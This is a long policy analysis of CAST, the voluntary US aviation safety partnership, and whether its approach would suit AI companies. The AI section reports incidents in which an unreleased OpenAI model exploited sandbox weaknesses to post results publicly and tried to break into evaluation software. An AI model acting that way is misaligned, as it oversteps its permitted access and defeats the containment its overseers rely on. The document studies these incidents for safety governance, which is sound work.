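Even a successful test would not directly show how many lives were saved. In 2004 the FAA admitted that it did not know how a 50 or 100 percent increase in runway incursions or controllers' errors would affect the risk of an accident. Similarly, halving the number of low-speed events would not necessarily halve the number of crashes, because training may prevent only the events that crews would have survived anyway.

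## Did voluntary action take the place of rulemaking?

Voluntary action did not take the place of rulemaking on stall and upset training. CAST's voluntary programme came first, and a binding rule followed more than ten years later, after a crash and an act of Congress. Voluntary action largely did replace rulemaking on mode awareness, because the FAA's detailed advice on keeping track of autoflight modes is still not binding. For terrain warning systems, voluntary work took place alongside a mandate.

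### How upset training became compulsory

CAST never meant SE-31, its enhancement on advanced manoeuvres training, to stay entirely voluntary. In the 2003 plan, the Loss of Control Joint Safety Implementation Team wanted the FAA to amend Part 121 to require airlines to teach the subject in the classroom, but only to "promote" the simulator training. The team also listed an FAA proposal for new training rules that had been due by the end of 2001, more than a year before the plan's date.

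The team was more cautious about simulators because experts still disagreed about how realistic they were outside normal flight. A simulator that behaves differently from the aircraft can teach pilots the wrong reaction, which trainers call negative training.

This may already have happened at American Airlines, which had its own upset training, the Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program. In November 2001 the co-pilot of American Flight 587 reacted to another aircraft's wake with such violent rudder movements that the tail fin broke off. The National Transportation Safety Board found that one of the programme's simulator exercises could have led him to overestimate the effect of a wake and how hard he should respond. The board also blamed the design of the Airbus A300-600's rudder controls. American had gone further than the law required, but no binding standard specified what such a course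 should teach.

The dates below come mainly from the preamble to the final rule, the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1996 | The safety board recommends that the FAA require upset training |
| February 2003 | CAST's team completes the SE-31 plan |
| May 2004 | The FAA sets up a committee on crew training |
| April 2005 | The committee sends in its recommendations |
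| 12 January 2009 | The FAA proposes new training rules |
| 12 February 2009 | Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashes near Buffalo, New York |
| 1 August 2010 | Congress orders the FAA to require stall and upset training |
| 20 May 2011 | The FAA publishes a revised proposal |
| 12 November 2013 | The FAA publishes the final rule |
| 12 March 2019 | Deadline for airlines to comply with the main training requirements |

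The Colgan crash involved the kind of mistake that SE-31 was meant to prevent. Neither pilot noticed the speed falling. When the stick shaker warned of a stall, the captain pulled back on the controls instead of pushing forward, and the aircraft stalled. The crash happened six years after the SE-31 plan, so either Colgan had not adopted the training or the training had not worked for this crew.

Under the 2013 rule, every Part 121 airline had to train its pilots in a full flight simulator to:

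- recover from upsets;
- recover from stalls, including the activation of a stick pusher, which lowers the nose automatically;
- fly slowly by hand;
- fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings;
- fly instrument departures and arrivals by hand;
- recover from a bounced landing.

The rule also added two hours of classroom training on stalls and upsets for pilots qualifying on an aircraft, and 30 minutes for pilots in recurrent training. Instructors had to learn the limits of their simulators, which addressed the problem at American. Airlines had to include monitoring in their scenario-based training, and pilots had to follow their airline's monitoring procedures in flight.

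The rule went well beyond SE-31 in one respect. CAST's team had expected simulator training to stay within the aircraft's certified limits and to concentrate on recognising and preventing an upset, but the FAA wanted pilots to practise recovering from a full stall, which many simulators could not reproduce accurately. The FAA gave airlines five years to comply, largely because it first had to write new simulator standards and simulator owners then had to update their machines.

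### Did the voluntary phase delay the rule?

Voluntary action probably helped to prepare the rule, and it may also have made the delay easier to accept. By 2013 manufacturers, airlines and unions had spent years working out how to teach upset recovery. Their training aid, first distributed in 1998, was in its second revision. The FAA also noted that many of the new requirements matched the advice of expert committees set up after the 2010 law. If the FAA had tried to write a detailed rule in 1996, it would have had much less to draw on.

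But voluntary adoption had not taken the place of a rule. Many airlines design their own pilot training under the Advanced Qualification Program, a voluntary alternative to the FAA's standard syllabus. Several of them, including American, Delta, Continental and JetBlue, complained that the FAA had underestimated what the proposal would cost them. The agency reviewed the matter and found that their existing programmes generally did not cover the new classroom and simulator requirements, so it raised its cost estimate.

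This is some of the best public evidence on SE-31, and it is discouraging because some of the country's largest airlines still had substantial gaps ten years after the plan. The comparison is not exact, because an airline could have followed SE-31 fully and still not met the stricter rule. The FAA also acknowledged that some airlines might already have introduced a number of the new requirements.

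There is no sign that CAST tried to delay the rule. A more likely cause of the delay is that the FAA combined upset training with a complete rewrite of the training rules for pilots, flight engineers, flight attendants and dispatchers. Airlines and their trade associations called the revised proposal too prescriptive. In 2013 the FAA set aside most of the rewrite, a choice it could have made years earlier, explaining that finishing it would cause unacceptable delay given the risk.

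The voluntary programme may still have reduced the pressure on the FAA to issue a rule quickly. When CAST's experts scored SE-31, they assumed that every airline would adopt it by 2007. On that assumption, a rule would have prevented no further accidents.

The number of lives an earlier rule would have saved is hard to estimate. The FAA identified 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009, with 601 deaths, that the new training might have prevented or made less severe. Two of them, American 587 and a USAir crash near Pittsburgh in 1994, account for 397 of the deaths and happened before SE-31 existed. Of the five accidents the FAA described at length, only the Colgan crash, which killed 50 people, both came after the SE-31 plan and involved its subject.

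Airlines also disputed the 22-year period the FAA used to estimate the rule's benefits. The agency repeated the calculation with only the last ten years, and the estimated benefits rose by about 17 percent.

CAST continued its voluntary work while the FAA finished the rule. SE-196, adopted after the study of crews who lost awareness of their aircraft's attitude or energy state, covered much of the same training as the rule. CAST's *Training* (2018), the plan for the enhancement, called for airlines to retrain their pilots in stall recovery by June 2016 and in upset recovery by August 2016, at least two and a half years before the legal deadline. CAST later marked both actions as complete. A voluntary enhancement can therefore introduce some of a rule's requirements early.

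The FAA's rule costs an airline more than SE-196 because it made training longer, both in the classroom and in the simulator. In SE-196, CAST assumed that airlines would improve their existing training without lengthening it. A partnership that needs its members' consent will find it easier to agree on using existing hours better than on paying thousands of pilots for additional ones.

### When the safety board asked for a rule

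The final rule addressed seven recommendations from 1996 to 2010 in which the National Transportation Safety Board asked the FAA to "require" something. The oldest concerned training for upsets, including those that occur while the autopilot is flying. The FAA took 17 years to turn it into a rule, and airlines then had more than five years to comply. In the meantime, they had a 1995 FAA bulletin and the 1998 training aid, but they didn't have to use either.

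A recommendation on runways shows the difference between advice and a requirement. In August 2006 a Comair crew at Lexington, Kentucky, took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 people died. The board then recommended that the FAA require crews to confirm that they were at the assigned runway before entering it. The FAA had already given advice on this in an advisory circular and two safety alerts. The board wanted a requirement consistent with that advice so that every airline would have to follow it. The 2013 rule added to the pre-takeoff procedures that pilots must practise and demonstrate.

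The board can ask for a rule more freely than the FAA can write one, because it does not have to pay for its recommendations or weigh them against other uses of the money. Still, in these cases the FAA eventually agreed that advice was not enough.

### Why mode awareness stayed in guidance

The FAA has repeatedly advised airlines on automation and manual flying since CAST published its model policy in 2008, but little of that advice has become binding.

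In January 2013 the FAA issued a one-page safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. An analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and the FAA warned that constant use of the autopilot could make pilots slower to recover from a dangerous situation. It encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for instance when workload was low. It also noted that pilots on long flights may get little practice because they share the flying with extra crew.

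In its report that September, the joint working group recommended that the FAA revise its circulars on automation or write new ones. In January 2014 the FAA set up ACT ARC, the committee of training experts, and asked it how crews should confirm mode changes. The committee answered in 2016 with *Recommendation 16-3*.

It was blunt about the cause of the problem. Manufacturers had made the pilots' task harder by designing so many modes, with such complicated relationships between them. Better designs would take a long time, so pilots needed to understand the aircraft they already had. The committee found that airlines' instructions to pilots varied significantly and might not be good enough. It compared four ways of keeping both pilots aware of the modes:

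| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Call out every change | Both pilots hear it | Crews drop the callouts when they are busy |
| Point to the display | Works when one pilot is occupied with another task | Crews may also skip it when they are busy |
| Each pilot checks silently | Keeps the cockpit quiet | Nobody else can tell whether the pilot looked |
| Combine the three | Saves callouts for critical or unexpected changes | The airline must decide which changes those are |

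ACT ARC thought a combination might work best but left the details to each airline. Its members unanimously recommended that the FAA put this into guidance, and did not recommend a rule.

The committee's analysis gives a good reason not to require callouts by rule. A rule could require them, because an inspector can hear them. But the committee considered callouts less important than whether the pilot understands what the mode will do and which one will come next. A rule would have made callouts compulsory, which crews tend to drop when busy, without ensuring that crews understood the modes. It would also have suited some cockpits better than others.

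Upset training is easier to regulate because an airline can schedule a stall exercise, an instructor can watch the pilot do it, and an inspector can find it in the syllabus.

In May 2017 the FAA issued a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, based on the committee's work. It begins with the six types of manoeuvre that the 2013 rule had made compulsory in training. For regular flights, the agency advised, but did not require, airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals from time to time, and to let the captain decide when this is safe. It advised against blanket statements, such as a ban on manual flying at night, and quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless an airline had scientific evidence for them.

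The objection to quotas is sensible, because nobody had established how many hours of manual flying a pilot needs. But the FAA could have made a simpler rule requiring every airline to have a written policy that permits manual flying in suitable conditions and sets out what pilots should do when the automation confuses them. Inspectors could have checked for the policy by reading each airline's manual. The rule would have applied to the airlines that federal auditors found discouraging manual flying despite the FAA's advice.

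The FAA later prepared a questionnaire, *SAFO Survey for Training*, to find out how airlines and other operators had responded to the 2017 alert. It planned for 324 respondents. If the FAA had issued a rule instead, it would have learned much of this from its own inspectors.

The FAA issued the detailed guidance in November 2022, in its advisory circular *Flightpath Management*. The circular covers manual flying, automated systems, monitoring and energy management, and has an appendix on mode awareness procedures. Its first principle is that managing the flight path is always the highest priority for the whole crew. Each pilot must also be fully able to fly the intended path by hand. The FAA told the journalist David Shepardson that the circular would help pilots avoid relying too much on automation.

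The circular is not binding, but the FAA states in it that Part 121 already requires airlines to train pilots in all four topics. An airline therefore has to teach its pilots to manage automated systems, and the pilot who is not flying has to monitor the aircraft. The airline decides how the crew should confirm a mode change and when they should turn the autopilot off.

The circular appeared 26 years after the FAA's team reported weaknesses in mode awareness and nine years after the working group recommended new guidance. The FAA lists the circular as active, and no binding rule on mode awareness or on manual flying during regular flights appears to have followed.

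### A mandate and voluntary work together

The FAA has required airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system since the 1970s. The early systems measured height above the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In the 1990s manufacturers introduced a version that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. American Airlines, whose Boeing 757 had crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, was among the airlines that began installing it before the FAA required it. In March 2000 the FAA made the new type compulsory and gave airlines five years to install it in existing aircraft.

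The mandate made sure that every airline had the warning equipment, and CAST worked voluntarily on what the equipment could not do by itself. In 2000 it endorsed training to help crews avoid flying into the ground, and it later helped reduce the equipment's false warnings. This voluntary work gave pilots more reason to trust the equipment.

The low-speed alerts that CAST wanted for older aircraft were, like the terrain systems, warning devices that had to be fitted to aircraft already in service. The FAA ordered the terrain systems, but CAST asked manufacturers for the low-speed alerts, and they reported that fitting them to out-of-production types was not feasible. Terrain systems had other advantages, since a finished product was on the market and flight into terrain was killing far more people. Even so, CAST's request left manufacturers free to refuse in a way that an FAA mandate would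 not have.

| Subject | Voluntary work | What became binding | What airlines still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls and upsets | Training aid of 1998, SE-31, SE-196 | Classroom and simulator training | Any training beyond the minimum |
| Mode awareness | SE-30, safety alerts, 2022 circular | Training in the general topics, and a duty to monitor | How to confirm modes, and when to fly by hand |
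| Terrain warnings | Early installation, training, fewer false warnings | The equipment itself | Training and procedures beyond the legal minimum |

### What stands behind "voluntary"

CAST's own team asked for a regulation in SE-31, so Millam (2016) oversimplified in *Big Brother vs. Safety* by writing that CAST achieves improvements without the government pushing legislation or regulation to force them. Millam, a vice president of the Flight Safety Foundation, was arguing for CAST's method after a meeting at which airline safety staff had described it to carmakers. Millam also wrote that the FAA continues to watch most airlines and reserves enforcement for those that are unwilling or unable to meet basic standards.

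The FAA has considerable power to enforce those standards. It can suspend or revoke the operating certificate that an airline needs to carry passengers. It has a separate office of inspectors for each major airline. In 2010 it could fine an airline up to $25,000 for every flight that broke a rule, according to *The Promise of Collaborative Voluntary Partnerships* (Mills, 2010). Russell Mills, a political scientist, studied three FAA programmes in which airlines or their employees report their own safety problems.

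Airlines can respond quickly when inspectors take an interest. After the Colgan crash, the FAA checked whether airlines had a system for retraining pilots who had failed tests. Some had none when the inspections began in June 2009. By January 2010 every airline had at least part of one, although the FAA did not make such systems compulsory until the 2013 rule. An airline that declines a recommendation knows that the same inspectors will return to inspect its other work.

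Even the safety alerts carry a note that their content may help airlines meet their statutory duty to provide the highest possible degree of safety. The FAA adds that another action may work just as well, so an airline can ignore the recommendation but may have to explain what it did instead. Since 2018, compulsory safety management systems have made that explanation harder to avoid. Congress ordered the FAA to write the rule requiring these systems in the same 2010 law that made upset training compulsory.

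Airlines also have financial reasons to act. After a crash, victims' families can sue, and their lawyers may ask why the airline disregarded published advice. Airlines must carry liability insurance, and insurers can charge an airline more if they consider it risky. These pressures are strongest for dangers that outsiders can see. An insurer is more likely to notice a run of accidents than a manual that lacks a paragraph on mode changes.

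MITRE, a non-profit that handles the shared safety data for the FAA, attributes the success of aviation's collaborative approach partly to changes in the regulatory and legal framework. The law protects much of what airlines disclose, which gives them more reason to be open. MITRE says the FAA still has no tolerance for intentional recklessness. Careless airlines would have less reason to take part without that enforcement.

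### The case for relying on voluntary action

Mills uses the "regulation dilemma" to explain why cooperation is attractive but fragile. A regulator can police companies strictly or cooperate with them, and a company can hide its failings or report them. Both sides spend least when the regulator cooperates and the company reports. But the regulator fears that companies will exploit its leniency, and the company fears that the regulator will punish it for what it admits.

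In the late 1980s, Continental Airlines hired former FAA inspectors to audit its operation and reported the violations they found to the FAA, which fined the airline for them. The fines gave other airlines a reason not to disclose their own violations. In 1990 the FAA began to offer reduced penalties to airlines that disclosed a problem and fixed it.

The information gained this way can be worth more than the lost fines. By 2012, airline employees were filing more than 60,000 reports a year under another of the programmes (Mills, Koliba and Reiss, 2018, *Ensuring Compliance From 35,000 Feet*). One airline manager told the researchers that the reports would stop as soon as anyone broke the promise of confidentiality. CAST depends on the same trust because it uses shared data to choose its enhancements.

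Speed is a weaker argument for voluntary action than it seems. CAST's plan allowed two years for SE-31's training material, whereas the rule took more than ten. But the FAA needed nine years to produce the circular that the working group recommended, even though circulars are not binding. Much of the delay seems to come from the FAA's pace and the difficulty of getting experts to agree, which affect guidance as well as rules.

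A better argument for voluntary action is that experts change their minds, as they did about levels of automation between 2008 and 2013. If the FAA had put levels into Part 121 in 2008, airlines would have had to follow them until the agency completed another rulemaking. Advice is probably better than a rule for a subject that experts still understand poorly, because advice is easier to correct.

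### What can go wrong

Critics of voluntary programmes say that regulators who cooperate with an industry end up serving it, a problem scholars call capture. Mills gives two examples from outside aviation. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and several of those banks failed or nearly failed in the financial crisis. The commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work", noting that banks could opt out of supervision. In the Gulf of Mexico, the offshore drilling regulator accepted companies' assurances that their blowout preventers worked. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers.

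Something similar happened at the FAA. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that 47 of its Boeing 737s had missed compulsory inspections for fuselage cracks. Under the disclosure programme it should have stopped flying them at once, but it kept them in service for several more days. Six turned out to have cracks. The FAA supervisor responsible had recorded that the flights had stopped. He was a close friend of the Southwest manager who handled relations with the FAA and had once worked for him there. An FAA inspector had been raising concerns about the airline's records since 2003.

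The case became public at a congressional hearing in April 2008. The FAA meanwhile ordered an audit of other airlines. Through ordinary inspection, its inspectors found that 16 of the 17 American Airlines MD-80s they re-examined did not comply with another binding order, a problem the partnership had not found.

Mills still advised the FAA to keep its voluntary programmes, but to use them alongside traditional enforcement and never in place of it. Eight years later, Mills and colleagues argued that companies facing no threat of fines or of losing their certificate will often put their obligations to shareholders first. They also found that a third party helps. In the employee reporting programme, a union representative sits with the airline and the FAA, and all three must agree on how to handle each report. This makes it harder for the airline to deceive the regulator and for the regulator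 to punish people for being honest.

The evidence for this is thin, consisting mainly of 13 interviews, two observed meetings and official documents. The programmes also differ from CAST in that they deal mostly with possible breaches of existing rules, while CAST proposes measures the rules do not yet require. CAST cannot excuse a violation, so a scandal like Southwest's is less likely there.

Because CAST decides by consensus, its members may never propose the measures they would find most expensive. The assumption in SE-196 that training would not get longer shows how this can limit an enhancement before anyone objects to it. CAST includes unions, which Mills and colleagues would count in its favour, but a union that wants better training still needs the airlines to agree to pay for it.

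Voluntary action also does little about the airlines that most need to change. The enforcement Millam describes applies to companies that fall below basic standards. The FAA has no direct way to penalise an airline that meets every rule but ignores the advice on automation, even though its competitors may be paying for training that it has avoided.

Industry influences rules too, as the airlines showed when they objected to the FAA's training proposal, but they had to do it in public. The FAA received about 130 comments on the revised version and explained in print how it had dealt with the main objections. Some of the comments came from the Families of Continental Flight 3407, relatives of the people who died in the Colgan crash. They generally supported the proposal but doubted that its plan for retraining weak pilots would work. They could raise that doubt with the FAA because it was writing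 a rule, but they have no seat on CAST.

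## Would the model work for AI companies?

Parts of CAST's model could work for AI companies, especially confidential sharing of incident reports. But these companies have no agreed measure of harm and no established accident investigator, and their products change faster than CAST could finish a study. The US government has shown that it can keep a powerful AI model off the market, though it has not published the standards it applies.

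### Two proposals based on aviation

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew lessons from aviation and nuclear power for two new groups of AI companies. The two groups are the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association of leading developers, and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a larger group that the government's standards agency set up. The researchers argued that voluntary initiatives can use the companies' own expertise and resources to reduce risk without burdening them too much. They addressed five recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators, so they apparently did not expect companies to manage alone.

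A proposal from October 2025 follows CAST more closely. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, James Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, wrote that AI companies were working on safety separately and mostly waiting for something to go wrong, as early aviators had. He suggested a group like CAST for AI companies, regulators, academics and other interested parties. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe answers to both the company and the new group. The group would also collect data from AI systems and look for early signs of danger, as analysts do with flight data.

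The button would work for failures that users can see, but it would miss some of the most serious ones. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described an unreleased OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions about where to post the result of an experiment. It was running in a sandbox, a test environment without access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox so that it could post the result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. No customer was involved, so nobody outside OpenAI could have reported it.

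Pilots are good at reporting problems because they know what the aircraft should be doing. AI users often don't know when an answer is false. The closest equivalent to a pilot in an AI company is probably an employee who tests or monitors the model, and an AI version of CAST would need reports from those employees more than from the public.

Higgins cited the risk of dying on a US airliner, now less than one in 98 million, as evidence of what aviation's approach can achieve. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that airlines became safer because regulators forced them to. Neither account fits the whole record, since terrain warning systems needed both a mandate and voluntary work.

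### What carmakers took from aviation

Airline safety staff had already tried to pass CAST's method on to another industry, describing it to carmakers in 2016 at the meeting Millam wrote about. Two years later, several carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, formed a data-sharing partnership that closely resembles aviation's. The companies send data on their vehicles' equipment to MITRE, which also handles the airlines' data. MITRE matches the equipment data with police crash reports, and the partnership publishes only combined results.

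In 2022 the partnership reported that cars with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without them. CAST has never published a comparable result for its automation work. The carmakers had two advantages. Cars crash often enough for analysts to measure the effect of a single feature, and police officers, who do not work for the carmakers, write the crash reports.

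In a separate voluntary pledge in March 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make automatic braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. All of them eventually did, some late. NHTSA still decided it needed a rule, and in 2024 it required more capable systems by September 2029. As with stall training for pilots, voluntary action spread the basic measure before the regulator demanded more.

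Data sharing would probably be the easiest part of the model for AI companies to copy. Their products handle so many requests that analysts could measure common failures, as the carmakers did. But AI has no equivalent of the police report, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

### Harm without a common unit

CAST could compare a training course with a cockpit display because it measured both by the fatal accidents they might prevent. AI companies would have to compare different dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon and one that ignores its operator's instructions. Few of these dangers have caused enough recorded deaths for the companies to rank them the way CAST did.

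Experts have no agreed way to test whether a model can improve itself, escape human control or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identified this problem in OpenAI's proposed federal framework. The framework depends heavily on the term "severe risk" but does not define it. OpenAI would leave the test methods to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, which would develop them later with the companies it was measuring.

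Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) has a narrower scope. Google would at first count a model as "frontier", or among the most advanced, if its training took more than 10^26 calculations. It would later replace this threshold with tests of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

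Such tests measure what a model can do, not how much harm it causes. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without them. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* also criticizes Google for helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. Google would deal with children's safety, jobs and privacy separately, through existing or amended laws. The airlines and manufacturers in CAST also helped choose which problems to work on, but few people would dispute that a fatal crash is a harm.

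A more modest measure might be enough at first. Companies could count how many times per million tasks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) gains access to a system it has no permission to use. If they all defined these events the same way, they could see whether a safeguard reduced the rate. They would still not know how many such events to expect before a disaster, just as the FAA could not calculate the risk of a collision from the number of runway incursions.

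### Accidents that companies investigate themselves

CAST's analysis teams started from the reports of official accident investigators, who did not work for the airline or the manufacturer. By the summer of 2026 there were plenty of AI incidents to study, but the public accounts of them came mainly from the developers.

OpenAI's account of its unreleased model is an example. In another incident, according to Kahn, the model had to submit solutions to evaluation software. After detecting that other models had privately submitted successful solutions, it tried to break into the software to see them. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards. It also concluded that it had to monitor an agent over an entire task, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together.

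This is the kind of lesson that CAST would turn into a safety enhancement, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. But OpenAI decided which incidents to describe and how much evidence to include. If it had misjudged the cause, other companies could have copied the wrong remedy. An independent investigator with access to the company's records could check OpenAI's account.

AI investigators would have one advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot repeat a flight with a crew that died in the crash. A developer can record every command an agent gives and then run the same task again, perhaps hundreds of times, to see how often the failure recurs.

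Much of aviation's incident reporting is also compulsory. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites the European Union's law on mandatory occurrence reporting as one reason aviation is a useful example for AI. Google has supported US state laws that require AI companies to report incidents, so at least one large developer accepts compulsory reporting in principle. However, reporting incidents to a state government does not yet create a shared database, and it does not provide an investigator.

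### How 16 companies kept their promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers and share information about risks. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

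| Group or commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 54% |
| OpenAI, the highest | 83.3% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13.3% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
| Ten other companies | 40.7% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92.2% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34.4% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their weights. The study gives the average score as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent matches the scores it describes for individual companies.

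The companies scored highest on their promise to mark AI-generated content, but that result overstates how well they did. Eight of the 16 companies did not make models that produce sound or images, and many of them got full marks because the promise did not apply to them. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9 percent.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Apple also had only five months between signing and the end of the study period. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that companies could be keeping promises without publishing evidence. They still thought most could disclose more without weakening their security, since at least one company had met each of the three requirements for protecting weights.

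The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 44.6 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. CAST had the same difficulty with its training in advanced manoeuvres.

### Public scores or private answers?

Wang and colleagues used only published evidence and named every company, while the FAA's questionnaires on CAST enhancements are confidential. A confidential questionnaire can make an airline look better than it is. Wang and colleagues' method can err in the other direction, because an AI company with excellent security can score zero if it keeps the details secret.

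Public scoring lets anyone see how Microsoft compares with Meta and dispute the evidence, whereas no equivalent figures exist for American airlines and the model automation policy. But scoring may reward companies for good documentation, because a company could raise its score by publishing a description of what it already does.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments fit each company's business and specify what evidence would count as completion. They also suggested that each company publish a report six months after signing. A clear standard of completion would also have helped CAST's work on automation policies.

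The best arrangement would probably combine the two methods. Auditors could examine companies' confidential records and publish the totals, as the Department of Transportation's inspector general did with nine airlines. But totals would conceal individual companies less well in AI than in aviation. If auditors reported that two of the three largest developers had failed a security test, readers would soon start guessing which two.

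### Sharing is easier to promise than to show

Wang and colleagues report that all 16 companies belonged to a group set up to share information, because all had joined the government's consortium. They found evidence that nine shared information with other companies, and that seven belonged to a group that passed on information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the government non-public access to their models. Joining a group is therefore a poor measure of whether companies share anything useful. The figures stop at the end of 2024 and may not include confidential exchanges.

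CAST kept membership from being merely nominal partly by having each organisation send someone with the authority to make commitments on its behalf. At AI companies, chief executives can promise staff and money, and in the summer of 2026 they were publicly discussing a joint safety body. It is less clear whether trust and safety teams have such authority. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that these teams had enough resources or authority at only two companies, Google and Inflection. If the teams supplied the representatives, some might be unable to promise that their company would delay a product.

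The government's seat might be harder to fill. Kahn reported that Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he used to work for Anthropic. In aviation, by contrast, a United Airlines executive who had co-chaired CAST went on to run the FAA's operations. A partnership needs people who understand both industry and government, and officials who stay long enough to keep their promises.

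### Can rivals agree not to compete on safety?

Higgins wrote that CAST's members decided early on not to compete on safety, and asked when anyone had last seen an airline advertise that it was safer than its rivals. Airlines have a strong interest in each other's safety, because a crash at one can frighten passengers away from all of them.

AI companies share that interest to some extent, since a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all of them. But they also compete to release better models first. An airline can keep flying while it improves its pilots' training, but an AI company that spends two extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Google wrote that a safety body should weigh security against "speed to market in a global race".

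The race also includes companies that would probably not join. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn described as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under an agreement among American developers, Chinese competitors could still release models without the same tests. A legal requirement for every model sold in the United States would apply to foreign companies too, but not to a model that another country built for its own military.

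Competing AI companies could still cooperate, starting with information that helps everyone and gives away little about their products, such as the methods criminals use to get around safeguards. They would find it harder to agree on anything that delays a release. CAST worked within a similar limit when it assumed that better stall training would take no extra time.

### A product that changes in months

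CAST took more than three years to get from its first loss-of-control team to a set of plans, and another five to publish its model automation policy. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* warns that a new AI model arrives every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. On this view, AI companies should learn from fields where risks also change quickly, such as financial markets, rather than from nuclear power.

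The White House commitments became dated in this way. In July 2023 they applied to models more powerful than any then available, and they named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the state of the art. By June 2026 the government was deciding whether the public could use GPT-5.6. A CAST-style team that started studying GPT-4's failures in 2023 might have finished its report at about the same time.

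But a fast-changing product is also easier to fix. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard for every user in a day, while CAST had to wait for airlines to replace their aircraft. A developer loses this advantage when it releases a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

The pace of change also strengthens the case for voluntary action, because AI researchers will probably change their minds more often than experts on cockpit automation did. Voluntary measures let companies try different methods before a government writes one into law, as Wang and colleagues noted. Companies have done so. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists the safety frameworks that companies including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI announced or updated around an international summit in February 2025.

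AI companies' frameworks are useful experiments only if somebody compares them, as CAST's review team did with airlines' automation policies. Reviewers could probably do this in months, and they wouldn't need an agreed measure of harm first.

### A voluntary order backed by export controls

CAST does its voluntary work under a regulator that can ground an airline. Until 2026 the US government had no obvious equivalent for AI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. In Section 3(c), the administration denied creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

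Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this amounted to licensing. No single step created a licence, he argued, but a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will not feel free to refuse a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the order. Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objected that the president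 was deciding alone and in secret which models people could use.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and who could see it (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider pattern of governing by broad executive discretion.

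The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* welcomes the order's plan for a government benchmark to determine when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, as a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order provided. A good benchmark would help a voluntary partnership as much as a licensing authority, since both need to know which models are dangerous.

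The government therefore has power over AI models, but it differs from the FAA's power over airlines. An airline can read the FAA's rules and show that it meets them, whereas the framework for AI is unpublished, so an AI company has little way of knowing which precautions would satisfy the government.

This uncertainty could discourage the openness that CAST depends on. Anthropic itself announced in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities, and two months later the government restricted the model. Other developers may conclude that revealing less is safer, as airlines had reason to after the FAA fined Continental for violations the airline had reported itself.

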